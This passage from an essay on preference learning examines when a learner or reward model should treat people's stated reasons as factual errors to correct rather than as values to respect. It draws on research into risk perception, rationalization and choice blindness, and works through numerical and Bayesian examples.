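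De Font-Reaulx's other example is someone who smokes only because of a false belief that smoking barely affects their health. He leaves open whether an AI should help this person smoke, but the case for correcting the error is about as strong as it gets. On his account, the value someone puts on an outcome is its value to them in itself plus the difference they think it makes to other things they care about. Suppose a smoker gets 3 points of enjoyment from smoking and would lose 50 points by becoming seriously ill. If he thinks smoking adds one percentage point to his risk, it is worth 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 to him, so he smokes. If it really adds 20 percentage points, its value is 3 − 10 = −7, and he would stop if he knew.

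Suppose another smoker has the same false belief but gets 15 points of enjoyment. Smoking is worth 14.5 to her now and would still be worth 5 if she knew the risk. Both smokers might say "it hardly does you any harm". De Font-Reaulx's case is clear because it is hypothetical, so he can specify that the person would not smoke without the false belief.

With a real smoker, the obvious course is to explain the risk and let him decide. The argument matters when that isn't possible, for example when a company trains a reward model on judgments from thousands of annotators it can no longer reach.

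The second premise is usually the weak one, because a person's false belief may not be an actual reason for their preference. The learner also needs to know what the person would want if the belief were corrected, which is harder than knowing that they would want something different. A woman who opposes a chemical plant because she thinks it causes cancer might, once reassured, welcome the plant, ask for a smaller one, or start worrying about the lorries.

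### Fear as a mistake about risk

Governments face the same choice when the public fears something that scientists consider safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that public fears often come from quick mental shortcuts. For example, people judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of a case, so they tend to overestimate deaths from tornadoes and underestimate deaths from diabetes. In his view, democratic governments should respond to people's "values, not to their blunders".

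To separate the two, he wanted expert agencies, insulated from politics, to make many of these decisions by cost-benefit analysis. Scientists estimate the size of a risk, and economists estimate how much people care about avoiding it, often from the extra pay they demand for dangerous work. Suppose workers want an extra $100 a year to accept an additional one-in-100,000 chance of dying. Together, 100,000 such workers would receive $10 million for one expected death, so the agency values each life a regulation saves at $10 million.

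This is a belief–value decomposition for a whole population. In the formula S = d·L + r, d comes from scientists and L from wages, but the calculation has no estimate of r. If people object to what a technology does to their way of life, as well as to the deaths it might cause, the calculation leaves out the first objection.

Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005), in *Fear of Democracy*, replied that many public fears express this kind of value. Through what they call cultural cognition, people tend to form views about risk that reflect and reinforce their picture of a good society. People who favour social hierarchy and free markets tend to think industry is safe, because regulating it would cast doubt on both. Egalitarians who dislike commerce tend to think industry is dangerous. In the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016), Kahan recalled another objection to Sunstein's account,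 that a general human weakness for shortcuts can't easily explain why disputes over climate change, gun control and nuclear power divide the public into opposing camps.

If Kahan and colleagues are right, an agency that sets these fears aside is overriding values while believing that it has only removed errors. Yet they suggest that this might be the best defence of Sunstein's plan, because arguments about whose way of life the law should endorse are divisive, and a calculation in dollars and deaths avoids them. In *Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein*, a 2005 post on the law blog Balkinization, Kahan similarly thought that talking about deterrence could be a way to avoid open conflict over values. Some people who say "because it deters murder" may therefore be offering the polite version of their view, as Tom did when he talked to the reporter about traffic instead of his dog, in which case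 correcting their figures would not change what they want.

Sunstein (2006), in *Misfearing*, replied that cultural cognition is itself a product of limited human reasoning, partly because people are influenced by those around them. A false belief that someone picked up from their own side is still false, and he thought it "hardly undemocratic" for officials to ignore errors of fact. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, still held that a commitment to democracy forbids simply dismissing such views. But they admitted they were ambivalent, and said they had overstated their position if they seemed to think that democracy must respect every culturally grounded view of risk, however factually wrong.

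Much of this dispute is about where false beliefs come from, which doesn't settle whether a preference depends on them. A preference can depend on a motivated belief, and someone can make an innocent mistake that doesn't affect her preference. For example, she may carelessly misremember a statistic about a pesticide but oppose the pesticide because she thinks farmers should interfere less with nature. Correcting the statistic wouldn't change what she wants.

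Kahan and colleagues also thought that people whose view of a risk comes from their cultural commitments would mostly keep their policy preferences after seeing the error, because they would regard the commitments as justification enough. That fits the immigration experiments, in which correct figures barely moved attitudes, but not the estate tax, where one fact more than doubled support for an increase. A learner therefore can't assume in advance whether correcting an error will change a preference.

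Even a preference that remains after factual errors are corrected may not deserve to be satisfied. Suppose an egalitarian accepts that a factory's emissions harm nobody but still wants to ban them because she dislikes big business. A government could reasonably refuse, but it would be openly rejecting her value for reasons she could dispute. Telling her that she is confused about the chemistry would misdescribe the disagreement.

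### Whether more careful thinking helps

If people misjudge risks because they rely on shortcuts, as Sunstein argues, those who reason most carefully should agree with the experts and with each other. Kahan and his colleagues spent about ten years testing this. Kahan reports in the Cultural Cognition Project's article that the people who scored highest on measures of careful reasoning were the most divided over climate change, fracking and the carrying of concealed handguns.

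A survey can't show why, since people who score well may also follow politics more closely and know better what their side thinks. Kahan and others therefore ran an experiment, reported in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*. They gave people the results of an invented medical trial and asked whether a skin cream had helped. To answer correctly, people had to compare proportions. Suppose 200 patients improved with the cream and 100 got worse, while 80 improved without it and 20 got worse. More patients improved with the cream, but only 67% of those who used it did, against 80% of those who didn't. Fewer than half of the participants answered correctly, and those who were better with numbers did better, whatever their politics.

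Other participants got the same kind of table labelled as a study of gun control and crime. When the correct answer was that gun control had reduced crime, liberals who were good with numbers usually found it. Conservatives rarely did, and being good with numbers didn't help them. When the correct answer was that crime had increased, the pattern reversed. People seem to have used their ability mainly when they disliked the obvious answer.

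This is a problem for a learner that predicts a corrected preference by imagining the person after more reflection. On a disputed subject, more reflection might leave the person's belief unchanged or make it more extreme. To predict what they would want with true beliefs, the learner has to substitute the true belief directly and hold everything else fixed. That may be unrealistic too. A man who loosened his ties to his party enough to accept the evidence on climate change might also have dropped some of the party's other commitments, so his values after the correction might differ from his current ones.

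On risks that no political camp has adopted, such as artificial sweeteners and mobile-phone radiation, Kahan found the pattern that Sunstein would expect. In every cultural group, people who knew more science agreed more with scientists. As a rough guide, a learner could more readily treat a belief as a simple error when disagreement shrinks with knowledge. However, these findings come from Kahan's own group, and they concern beliefs, so they don't show whether people who dropped a belief would also drop the preferences built on it.

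### Purifying preferences

Economists have a version of the same dispute in which the suspected errors are inconsistent choices. Here Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler argued for "nudges", small changes in how options are presented that steer people towards choices that make them better off by their own standards. They define those standards by the choices people would have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited mental ability and complete self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, call this approach preference purification. It treats inconsistent choices as mistakes and tries to reconstruct the consistent preferences underneath.

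Infante and colleagues accept that this makes sense in some cases. Energy companies often sell the same gas or electricity under different tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest supplier. Since customers surely prefer to pay less for the same thing, an observer can rank the tariffs by price without asking anyone's opinion, and call a more expensive choice a mistake.

Other inconsistencies come with no such ranking. In a 1990 experiment, students who had just received a free coffee mug typically asked $7.12 to sell it. Students who could choose between a mug and cash typically valued the mug at $3.12. Both groups could go home with either a mug or money, so the difference looks irrational, but nothing indicates which price is mistaken. If a learner corrected the sellers' valuation to $3.12, it might erase a real attachment to the mug.

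Infante and colleagues argue that the problem would remain even for a perfect reasoner. They imagine Joe, who chooses between cake and fruit in a cafeteria by taking whichever is at the front of the counter, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings along with Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and all published information. SuperReasoner knows exactly what the cake would do to his health and how much he would enjoy it. He may still find that his reasons don't favour either one, while feeling drawn, as Joe does, to the one at the front. He makes no error in reasoning if he takes it. So someone using purification may be looking for a hidden preference between cake and fruit that Joe doesn't have.

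Infante and colleagues conclude that economists are assuming an "inner rational agent", a perfectly consistent chooser trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. In *The Econ within or the Econ above*, Beck (2023) defends purification without that assumption. He distinguishes procedural rationality (how people reason) from structural rationality (whether their attitudes fit together) and argues that purification needs only structural rationality.

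False factual beliefs are more like the tariffs than the mugs, because whether executions deter murder doesn't depend on how anyone feels about it. Replacing d with the true figure is therefore easier to defend than choosing between $7.12 and $3.12. But Joe's problem comes back after this correction. In the original example, Person A becomes indifferent between the two policies. A learner that must recommend one has to find something else A cares about, and can't claim to have uncovered A's true wish.

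Some methods of purification can also treat a value as an error. Infante and colleagues describe a proposal by the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin for identifying false beliefs from how people bet. If the beliefs implied by the bets don't match the real frequencies, the method counts this as a "revealed mistake in beliefs" and estimates what the person would have chosen without it.

The ice-cream seller was indifferent between £10 if it rains and £10 if it stays dry. Suppose he knows that it rains on one day in three, and money is worth twice as much to him in the rain. A planner using this method assumes that money is worth the same to him in all weathers, and so concludes that he wrongly thinks rain has a 50% chance. The planner might then replace his rain ticket with one that pays £6 if it stays dry. By the planner's reckoning, the swap raises the ticket's worth from a guaranteed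 £3.33 to a guaranteed £4. By the seller's own values, it lowers it from a guaranteed £5 to a guaranteed £3. The planner has mistaken his greater need for money on wet days for a false belief about the weather.

Infante and colleagues describe a similar proposal for a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. In an earlier survey, the patient made hypothetical choices between treatments and gave contradictory answers. The proposal is to estimate from those answers how strongly he reacts to losses and how he distorts probabilities, then replace both with the values that expected utility theory prescribes. The replacement helps him if he reacted strongly to losses only because of the survey's wording. But if he really would mind losing his hearing more than he would enjoy regaining it, the doctor would be treating him according to somebody else's preferences.

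### Letting people decide what to revise

One way to avoid guessing is to show people the conflict and let them resolve it. The statistician Leonard Savage did this with his own choices in the 1950s. He had preferred Gamble 1 below to Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, a pair of preferences that violates expected utility theory. He then rewrote all four gambles as draws from the same 100 lottery tickets.

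| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| Gamble 4 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under Gambles 1 and 2, and the same under Gambles 3 and 4, so Savage decided that they shouldn't affect either choice. On the remaining tickets, Gamble 1 is identical to Gamble 3, and Gamble 2 to Gamble 4. He reversed one of his preferences and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Someone else who started with the same preferences could study the same table and keep both, because they care that only Gamble 1 guarantees a prize.

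Economists usually infer preferences from choices. In Caltech's *Mistakes and Rethinking Behavioral Economics*, Kirby Nielsen says it "sounds crazy" to tell a shopper who picked apples that she likes oranges more. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) looked for a way to let people identify their own mistakes. Earlier studies, including one by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in 1974, had collected only some of the necessary information, looked only at particular choices, or not paid people according to their answers.

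Nielsen and Rehbeck ran their main experiment with 224 people at Ohio State University. They asked participants whether they wanted each of six rules of consistent choice to choose for them, or would rather choose for themselves. One rule was that someone who picks A over B and B over C must also get A over C. Participants chose the rules about 85% of the time. To check that participants weren't agreeing with everything, the researchers also offered the opposite of each rule, such as giving this person C over A. Participants accepted those only about 10% of the time.

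Participants then chose between lotteries designed to tempt them into breaking the rules. Those who had asked for a rule broke it about as often as those who hadn't. When a choice broke a rule the participant had asked for, the researchers showed the two together and let the participant change the choice, drop the rule, do some of both or change nothing.

In 47% of these conflicts, participants changed their choices to fit the rule. In 13% they dropped the rule, and in just over a third they left the conflict unresolved. So a learner that corrected every violation without asking would have matched what people did in fewer than half the cases, even though they had all endorsed the rule beforehand. Nielsen and Rehbeck regard the unresolved conflicts as a puzzle and don't conclude that such violations are always mistakes. The 47% might also overstate how many violations were real mistakes. In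 a shorter online experiment, people with lower scores on a reasoning test were more likely to revise their choices to fit, and some may have deferred to a rule the researchers had shown them.

Nobody in these experiments was wrong about a fact, but the same design would also work for stated factual reasons. A researcher could show supporters of the death penalty their judgment, the reason they gave and the evidence against it, then let them change the judgment, withdraw the reason or keep both. If Person B understood himself well enough, he would withdraw the reason. A learner that always acts on the corrected preference never gives him that option, because it assumes the judgment must change whenever it conflicts with a stated reason.

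### What the two mistakes cost

A preference learner that corrects people's judgments can mistake a value for an error and override it, but if it leaves those judgments alone, it can treat people's errors as values and act on them.

Person A supports executions only to save lives, and Person B supports them only because he believes some criminals deserve them. Both scored 2 while they believed in deterrence. Suppose that executions in fact deter nobody, and that both people also object slightly to the expense of capital trials, which takes 1 point off each score.

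| | Score now | Score if they knew the truth | If the learner ends the death penalty | If the learner keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 1 | −1 | A gets the policy that A would want | The learner serves an error, and A is 1 point worse off |
| Person B | 1 | 1 | The learner overrides a value, and B is 1 point worse off | B gets the policy that he wants |

When the learner acts on A's error, the state keeps spending money and executing people for a purpose that A would call pointless, while A approves. When it overrides B's value, B lives under a law that he thinks lets murderers off lightly, and the learner records this as what he really wanted. The two losses are equal here only because of the numbers in the example. A later section discusses how to weigh them when the learner doesn't know whether someone is like A or B.

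### How overriding a value can go unnoticed

Mistaking a value for an error is the harder of the two mistakes for the learner to discover. Suppose the learner takes both stated reasons at face value and so models B as another Person A. It predicts that each of them would score the death penalty at −1 if they knew the truth. If it ends the death penalty and measures the result against these predicted preferences, it records a gain of 1 point for each person, or 2 in total. The real total is 0, because A gains a point and B loses one. If it had kept the death penalty, it would have recorded a loss of 2, although the real total would again have been 0. By its own measure the learner chose perfectly, so that measure doesn't reveal the mistake.

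B will complain, but the learner's model already predicts this, because in the model B still believes in deterrence and so supports the death penalty for now. His complaint therefore gives the learner no reason to change its estimate of his values. Suppose someone then shows him the research and he complains just as much. The learner can attribute this to distrust of the source, or to his judgment taking time to change. Such explanations are sometimes right, so the learner can always find one that seems reasonable.

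A policy that serves A's error can also look successful at first to a learner that measures success by approval, because A approves of it. But A may later read the research and object. This learner takes people's judgments as they stand, so it counts the objection against the policy and can change course.

Sunstein's expert agencies could make B's problem permanent in the same way. If an agency judges its decisions by lives saved and money spent, dropping a costly rule against a feared but harmless technology always counts as a gain. The figures would be the same whether people had misjudged the danger or objected to the technology for some other reason.

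Finding the mistake requires checking the learner's predictions against a result that doesn't depend on its own model. For example, the learner predicts that only 27% of people like A and B will support the death penalty once they believe it doesn't deter. If half of them are like A and half like B, the true figure is 50%, because 27% of the people like A and 73% of the people like B will still support it. A survey of 100 supporters who had really changed their minds about deterrence would usually be enough to detect the difference. The survey has to cover people whose belief has changed, because everyone else's answers fit the learner's model and the correct one equally well.

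## What a rationalization still reveals

Deterrence isn't an operative reason for Person B, so a learner that treats it as one will get his values wrong. But ignoring what he said would waste information. He could have said that murderers deserve to die, but he talked about deterrence instead, perhaps because he was guessing at his own motives or saying what he thought his listeners would accept. Having said it, he may also start to act on it.

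### Explaining one's own behaviour

Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, asks why people come to believe the reasons they make up for what they have done. People who have just bet on a horse, for example, become more confident that it will win. Cushman argues that instincts, habits and social norms make people act without weighing the consequences, but that evolution, experience and culture have shaped these influences so that the actions are usually useful. Someone who works out which belief or desire would have made such an action sensible, and adopts it, can learn something from the action.

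In Fiji, a taboo forbids pregnant and nursing women to eat certain seafood. Most of the forbidden species are toxic and especially dangerous to babies, but some are harmless. Most mothers obey simply because it is the custom. If one of these mothers says she avoids the seafood because it is dangerous, she is mistaken about her motive, but her claim is true of most of the species, and she can infer from it that she shouldn't feed them to someone who is ill.

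Cushman calls this kind of explanation a "useful fiction" and compares it to inverse reinforcement learning. The mother looks for beliefs and desires that would make her behaviour rational, just as a preference learner does with a taxi driver's routes. If he is right, a learner that has already watched her behave will gain little from hearing what she thinks her motive was, since she inferred it from the same behaviour. Her claim that the fish are dangerous is more useful, because someone can test it.

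A stated belief in deterrence could have a similar origin. Suppose people feel an urge to punish because punishing wrongdoers protected their ancestors. Someone who explains the urge by saying that punishment deters would be right about punishment in general, but could still be wrong to think that executions deter better than prison.

Cushman's argument is about biological fitness, and he leaves philosophers to decide whether improving fitness is the kind of improvement they want. A preference learner faces the same question, because if it treats every desire that people construct through rationalization as their own value, it may end up serving whatever helped their ancestors have children.

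The journal published Cushman's article with replies from other researchers. Stafford's *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated* challenges the evidence that rationalization is as widespread as Cushman supposes. The philosophers Samantha Berthelette and Christopher Kalbach accept his account for instincts and norms but not for habits. They think the actions in Cushman's examples are either intentional or not rationalized. One of his examples is a tennis player who habitually rushes to the net after serving, and says she wanted to win the point quickly. If that was her aim, she is reporting her reason rather than rationalizing.

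### Reasons made for an audience

Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier, in another reply to Cushman, argue that rationalizations mainly protect people's reputations. People are less likely to rationalize what they have done in private, and in experiments, people have come to believe that a boring task wasn't so boring. If the purpose of rationalizations were to improve decisions, they shouldn't depend much on who is watching or usually leave people with false beliefs.

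This objection builds on Mercier and Dan Sperber's claim that reasoning evolved mainly to change other people's minds. On this view, people give reasons to persuade, so a stated reason is evidence of what the speaker thinks the listener will accept. In one study that Altay and Mercier cite, asking people to justify their choices made participants in Hong Kong more likely to choose a compromise option, and participants in the United States less likely. Both groups moved towards what their local culture values.

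Cushman thinks both accounts could be partly right, while Altay and Mercier think they make conflicting predictions. Their evidence is strongest for people who expect to answer to someone, as Tom did when he told the reporter about traffic. His answer is good evidence of what he thinks the planning committee cares about, although it conceals his dog walks.

Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues (2023), in *Justifying Dissent*, measured how much a respectable reason helps someone with an unpopular opinion. They studied Democrats and independents who opposed the movement to defund the police, or cut police spending. In a separate survey, 80% of Democrats expected a significant or strong backlash if they expressed this view on social media.

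Participants read an article in which a Princeton criminologist argued that putting more police on the streets reduces violent crime. Those who agreed to join a campaign against defunding the police saw the article again, then decided whether to let the researchers post a tweet from their account. One version of the tweet said they had seen the article before joining the campaign, and the other said they had seen it after. Both were true, but only the first suggested that the article might have persuaded them. The researchers never posted the tweets.

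They then showed tweets of both kinds to other people, who guessed whether the author had donated to a Black civil rights organization and decided whether the author should get a $1 bonus, at no cost to themselves. A second pair of experiments studied a campaign to deport all illegal Mexican immigrants immediately. Republicans and independents watched a television clip claiming that illegal immigrants commit more violent crime, and this time the donation was to a charity for migrant children.

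| | Tweet says "after joining" | Tweet says "before joining" |
|---|---|---|
| **Against defunding the police** | | |
| Participants willing to post it | 55% | 66% |
| Readers who thought the author had donated | 27% | 35% |
| Readers who refused the author a bonus | 47% | 40% |
| **For deporting illegal immigrants** | | |
| Participants willing to post it | 47% | 64% |
| Readers who thought the author had donated | 9% | 14% |
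| Readers who refused the author a bonus | 80% | 73% |

Everyone who decided whether to post had seen the same article or clip and joined the same campaign, so a change in their own views can't explain why the wording mattered. The wording made no detectable difference for two causes that carry little stigma, protecting the Amazon rainforest and abolishing daylight saving time. When the researchers removed the references to Princeton and scientific evidence from the tweet about the police, its effect on readers nearly disappeared, though the samples were too small to be sure that credibility was the reason.

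Their model separates belief from value much as the death penalty formula does. A person's support for a policy is w + t, where w is the good they think it would do and t is their personal taste for it, which might include hostility to a minority. Here w and t correspond roughly to d·L and r. The audience can't observe t, and it punishes speakers according to how high it thinks their t is.

Suppose that t is spread evenly from −4 to 4, and that the penalty for speaking out is 0.8 times the average t the audience expects among speakers. People speak out if w + t exceeds this penalty. A new study then raises w from 0.4 to 1.

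| | Who speaks out | Share of people | Average t the audience expects | Cost of speaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No study | t above 2 | 25% | 3 | 2.4 |
| People have read the study, but the audience doesn't know | t above 1.4 | 32.5% | 3 | 2.4 |
| The audience knows they have read it | t above 1 | 37.5% | 2.5 | 2 |

The study persuades some people to speak out even when the audience doesn't know they have read it. Once the audience knows, speaking out is weaker evidence of an extreme taste, so speakers risk less disapproval and people with more moderate tastes also speak out. The two tweets in the experiment correspond to the last two rows.

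If supporters of the death penalty cite deterrence in public but say in private that murderers deserve to die, a learner can infer that they expect others to disapprove of retribution. But citing deterrence only hides their motive if the audience thinks deterrence could have persuaded them. Person B can hide his motive this way because his listeners believe that some people, like Person A, are persuaded by deterrence.

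### Motives under the arguments

A stated reason can also hint at a deeper motive. The psychologists Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding use the term "attitude roots" for the motives that sustain people's rejection of science, such as fears, worldviews, financial interests and the wish to belong to a group. For example, a man who is afraid of needles may say that a vaccine wasn't properly tested. Showing him the trial results addresses his argument but not his fear, and he may soon find another argument. Hornsey and Fielding recommend working with the motive instead of attacking the attitude directly.

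Health researchers have built an interviewing method on this idea. The interviewer asks about the person's concerns, acknowledges what is reasonable in the motive behind them, and only then corrects the false claim. The conversation before the correction is the useful part for a preference learner, because the person may reveal a concern that their argument left out.

A single argument is weak evidence of the motive behind it. Suppose that everyone who refuses a vaccine has one of three equally common motives: fear of needles, distrust of drug companies or resentment of government orders. Half of those who fear needles say that the vaccine was rushed, as do 40% of those who distrust the companies and 30% of those who resent the orders. Hearing someone make this argument raises the chance that they fear needles from 33% to only 42%.

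Hearing more of a person's arguments helps identify their motive if some of the arguments are typical of one motive, such as a claim that drug companies hid side effects. It helps less if people accept any argument that supports their side, as the Californians surveyed by Ellsworth and Ross tended to do with reasons about the death penalty.

### How a reason can become operative later

Even a false account of a past choice can affect the next one. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2013), Johansson, Hall and colleagues repeated their photograph trick with 40 people, using it on three of the 15 pairs of faces that each person judged. The participants later chose from the same pairs again, without the trick.

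Participants picked the same face as before 93% of the time if they had explained their real choice, but only 57% of the time after a swap. When they hadn't noticed the swap, they picked the same face 44% of the time, so more often than not they chose the one they had first rejected. They also rated rejected faces higher after a swap than without one, even when they saw the faces one at a time at the end of the experiment.

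Older experiments found that people like an item more after choosing it. But Chen and Risen found a flaw in these studies, which Keise Izuma and others have debated. A choice also reveals which item the person liked all along. Chen and Risen got the same pattern when people gave both ratings before choosing, so the choice couldn't have caused it. Swapping the faces avoids this problem because the experimenter decides which face the person seems to have chosen.

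Spending more time with the rejected face doesn't seem to explain the change either. In a second experiment, some people spent ten seconds holding the face they had rejected, knowing they had rejected it. They chose consistently 78% of the time, compared with 62% for people who had experienced a swap, though each group had only 20 people. Johansson and colleagues couldn't tell whether people's preferences changed because they believed they had chosen the face or because they had also explained why.

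*Depolarizing American voters* (Strandberg, Olson and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier study in which people who accepted altered answers to political questions shifted their attitudes towards those answers, and the change was still there a week later.

Their own experiments show a limit to this effect. Shortly before the 2016 presidential election, they asked 122 people in New York to compare Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on 12 traits, such as experience and trustworthiness. They secretly moved many of the answers towards the middle for a randomly chosen group. Its members corrected few of the changes, and 94% justified their apparently open-minded views. Yet they rated the two candidates' competence 53 points apart on average, compared with 48 points in the group with unaltered answers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In an online version with 498 people, the changes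 again had no detectable effect on which candidate people favoured overall.

Someone can therefore defend a moderate view of a candidate's traits without changing their mind about the candidate. Many of these voters had probably chosen a candidate long before they filled in the form. But the Swedish voters described earlier did move towards the other coalition after a similar trick, so a learner can't assume that this effect never changes political commitments.

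People may also act on a reason because others have heard them give it. Altay and Mercier argue that someone who offers a reason implies that they will keep following the values behind it, and loses credibility if they don't. The philosopher Victoria McGeer similarly argues that saying "I believe this" or "I want that" both describes a state of mind and commits the speaker to thinking and acting accordingly, and that other people hold the speaker to that commitment.

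Suppose Tom has told all his neighbours that he opposes the road because of the traffic. A new forecast then convinces everyone, including Tom, that the road will make his street quieter. He may drop his public opposition to avoid looking dishonest, so the reason he gave would affect what he does, even though he would still prefer to keep the wood for his dog walks. A learner should therefore take his stated reason seriously when predicting whether he will sign the next petition, but it should find out about the dog walks when deciding what would make him happier.

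### What each kind of statement can tell a learner

| What the speaker is doing | What the statement is evidence of | How a learner could check |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing why they made a choice, like the shoppers with the stockings | The past cause, if the guess is right | Change the supposed cause and see whether the choice changes |
| Finding a sensible purpose for a custom or habit, like the Fijian mother | A fact that would make the behaviour worthwhile | Test the claim itself |
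| Choosing a reason that listeners will accept, like Tom | The social norm, as the speaker sees it | Ask again in private, or before a different audience |
| Arguing from a fear or loyalty they haven't mentioned | The underlying motive, usually weakly | Ask about other concerns and look for a pattern |
| Defending a choice they now believe they made, like the participants with the swapped faces | Future conduct | Offer the choice again later |

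One statement can belong in several rows. Person B may cite deterrence because it sounds respectable, come to believe it is his reason, and later feel obliged to reconsider when a friend shows him the research. His statement would then be a poor guide to why he first supported the death penalty, but a fairly good guide to which evidence he would feel he had to answer.

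## How much weight a learner should give a stated reason

Person A supports the death penalty only to save lives, and Person B only because he thinks murderers deserve it. When one of them says "because it deters murder", a learner can tell who is speaking only to the extent that one is more likely than the other to say it. The learner can use Bayes' rule to turn that difference into a probability that the speaker is A, and use the probability to decide whether to act on the speaker's judgment, correct it or find out more.

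### The statement as evidence

Suppose the learner starts with even odds that the speaker is like A or like B. When it hears the statement, it multiplies the odds of A by a likelihood ratio:

odds of A afterwards = odds of A before × P(says it, if A) / P(says it, if B)

The probabilities in the table are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

| What the learner has heard or seen | Odds of A | Chance of A |
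|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 | 50% |
| "It deters", if A would say it with probability 0.9 and B with 0.1 | 9 | 90% |
| "It deters", if B would say it with probability 0.7 | 1.29 | 56% |
| The same, and support then survives a correction (0.2 for A, 0.9 for B) | 0.29 | 22% |
| The same, but support ends after the correction (0.8 for A, 0.1 for B) | 10.3 | 91% |

The learner reaches 90% only if it assumes that people like B nearly always mention desert. If B cites deterrence 70% of the time because it is the respectable answer, the statement shifts the learner's estimate by just six points. The person's reaction to a correction shifts it much further. The 0.2 allows for people like A who keep supporting the policy because they distrust the source of the correction or haven't yet connected the fact with the policy.

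Multiplying the ratios assumes that, once the learner knows a person's type, the person's first answer doesn't help predict their reaction. But people like B who cite deterrence may be the most anxious to look reasonable, and so the most likely to back down in front of an interviewer. If only 60% of them kept their support, the chance of A after a surviving judgment would be 30% instead of 22%.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives a general form of this calculation, in which the learner treats any feedback c as a choice from a set of things the person could have done:

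P(R, given c) ∝ P(R) × exp(β·R(c)) / Σ exp(β·R(c′))

Here P(R) is the learner's starting probability for the reward function R, and the fraction is the softmax rule with β in place of 1/σ. For stated reasons, the set would contain everything the person might have said, such as "it deters" and "they deserve it". The formula assumes that people tend to pick the feedback that best fits what they want. That assumption suits A, but it would put B's probability of saying "it deters" well below 0.7. A learner that gets reasons from people like B needs another term for how well listeners will receive a reason.

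### What polls can say about the probabilities

Even odds may overstate the chance that a supporter is like A. The Death Penalty Information Center's *New Gallup Poll Reveals Growing Number of Americans Favors Life Without Parole* (2025) describes a 2006 Gallup poll in which 65% of Americans supported the death penalty and 34% believed that it deters murder. Since A believes in deterrence, at most 52% of supporters could have been like A. The sociologists Radelet and Akers nevertheless wrote that much of the support for the death penalty rests on its presumed value as a deterrent.

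When Gallup asked supporters of the death penalty in May 2003 to explain their support in their own words, 57% said something about fairness, justice or the punishment fitting the crime, and 11% said that it deters crime. In an earlier poll, about a third of supporters said that evidence against deterrence would change their minds. If a third of supporters really were like A, then at most a third of the people like A can have been among the 11% who mentioned deterrence. So a learner shouldn't assume that people like A would say "it deters" 90% of the time in answer to an open question.

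That still leaves the likelihood ratio almost completely undetermined. The total would be 11% if 30% of people like A and 1.5% of people like B mentioned deterrence, and someone who mentioned it would then be 91% likely to be like A. The total would also be 11% if the shares were 3% and 15%, but the same person would then be 9% likely to be like A. Researchers can't tell from survey totals which case is true. They would have to record each person's reason, correct the belief, and see which people change their minds.

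### When to act on the corrected preference

Let p be the chance that the speaker is like A. If the learner acts on the corrected preference and the speaker is like B, it overrides a value, at a cost V. If it leaves the judgment alone and the speaker is like A, it serves an error, at a cost E. The expected cost of correcting is (1 − p)·V and the expected cost of leaving the judgment alone is p·E. Correcting is cheaper when p·E is greater than (1 − p)·V, which rearranges to

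p / (1 − p) > V / E

The learner should act on the corrected preference only if the odds that the original preference rests on a factual error are greater than the harm of overriding a value divided by the harm of acting on a mistaken preference.

Suppose overriding a value is three times as bad as failing to correct the judgment when A is true, perhaps because the learner is less likely to discover that it has overridden a value. The learner should then correct the judgment only if it is more than 75% sure of A, which means odds above 3. At 56% the odds are 1.29, so it should leave the judgment alone. At 90% it should correct it. If the two mistakes were equally bad, it should correct the judgment at 56% too.

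The ratio can also fall below 1. If a patient refuses a drug that would save his life because he thinks it contains something he's allergic to, withholding it because of a mistake is far worse than overriding an objection he may have to medicine. With a ratio of 0.1, the rule favours correction as soon as the chance of an error passes 9%. But the rule compares only two actions, and if the patient is awake, the doctor can also tell him what is in the drug.

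### Face value, silence and a model of the speaker

Suppose that serving an error has a loss of 1, overriding a value has a loss of 3, and the true probability that B would cite deterrence is 0.7. A learner that takes the reason at face value corrects everyone who gives it. Of these people, 44% are like B, so the learner's average loss is 0.44 × 3, or about 1.3 per person. A learner that ignores the reason and serves the judgment has an average loss of 0.56, because the other 56% are like A.

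A learner with a model of the speaker could do better than either, or worse. If it wrongly assumes that B would cite deterrence only 10% of the time, it will be 90% sure of A, correct everyone and incur a loss of 1.31, more than twice the loss from ignoring the statement. *Human irrationality* (2021) similarly shows, through theory and experiments, that a learner that wrongly assumes rational behaviour can make worse inferences than one that keeps its starting probabilities, while a learner with a correct model of someone's irrationality gets extra information from it.

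With the right model, the learner puts the chance of A at 56% and leaves the judgment alone. Its expected loss is 0.56, the same as if it had ignored the statement. When a wrong correction counts three times as much as a missed one, the model helps only if a statement could raise the chance of A above 75%. If the two errors counted equally, the learner would correct everyone who gives the reason, and its expected loss would be 0.44 instead of 0.56.

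Sorting people into two types is also a simplification. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) describes an experiment in which people predicted the choices of artificial agents whose preferences the researchers had fixed. It reports that a Bayesian model that let preferences vary continuously described these predictions better than one that sorted agents into types. A learner interpreting stated reasons should therefore allow for Person C, who cares about both lives and desert. The joint estimation methods described earlier already keep such a range of explanations open.

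### Asking a question or offering a fact

The learner could ask, "Would you still support it if it deterred nobody?" Suppose that 70% of people like A answer "no" and 80% of people like B answer "yes". These figures are also illustrative, and they allow for people who mispredict themselves or don't accept the hypothetical. After a "no", the chance of A is 82%, so the learner corrects the judgment, and after a "yes" it leaves the judgment alone. Asking the question lowers its average loss from 0.56 to 0.43.

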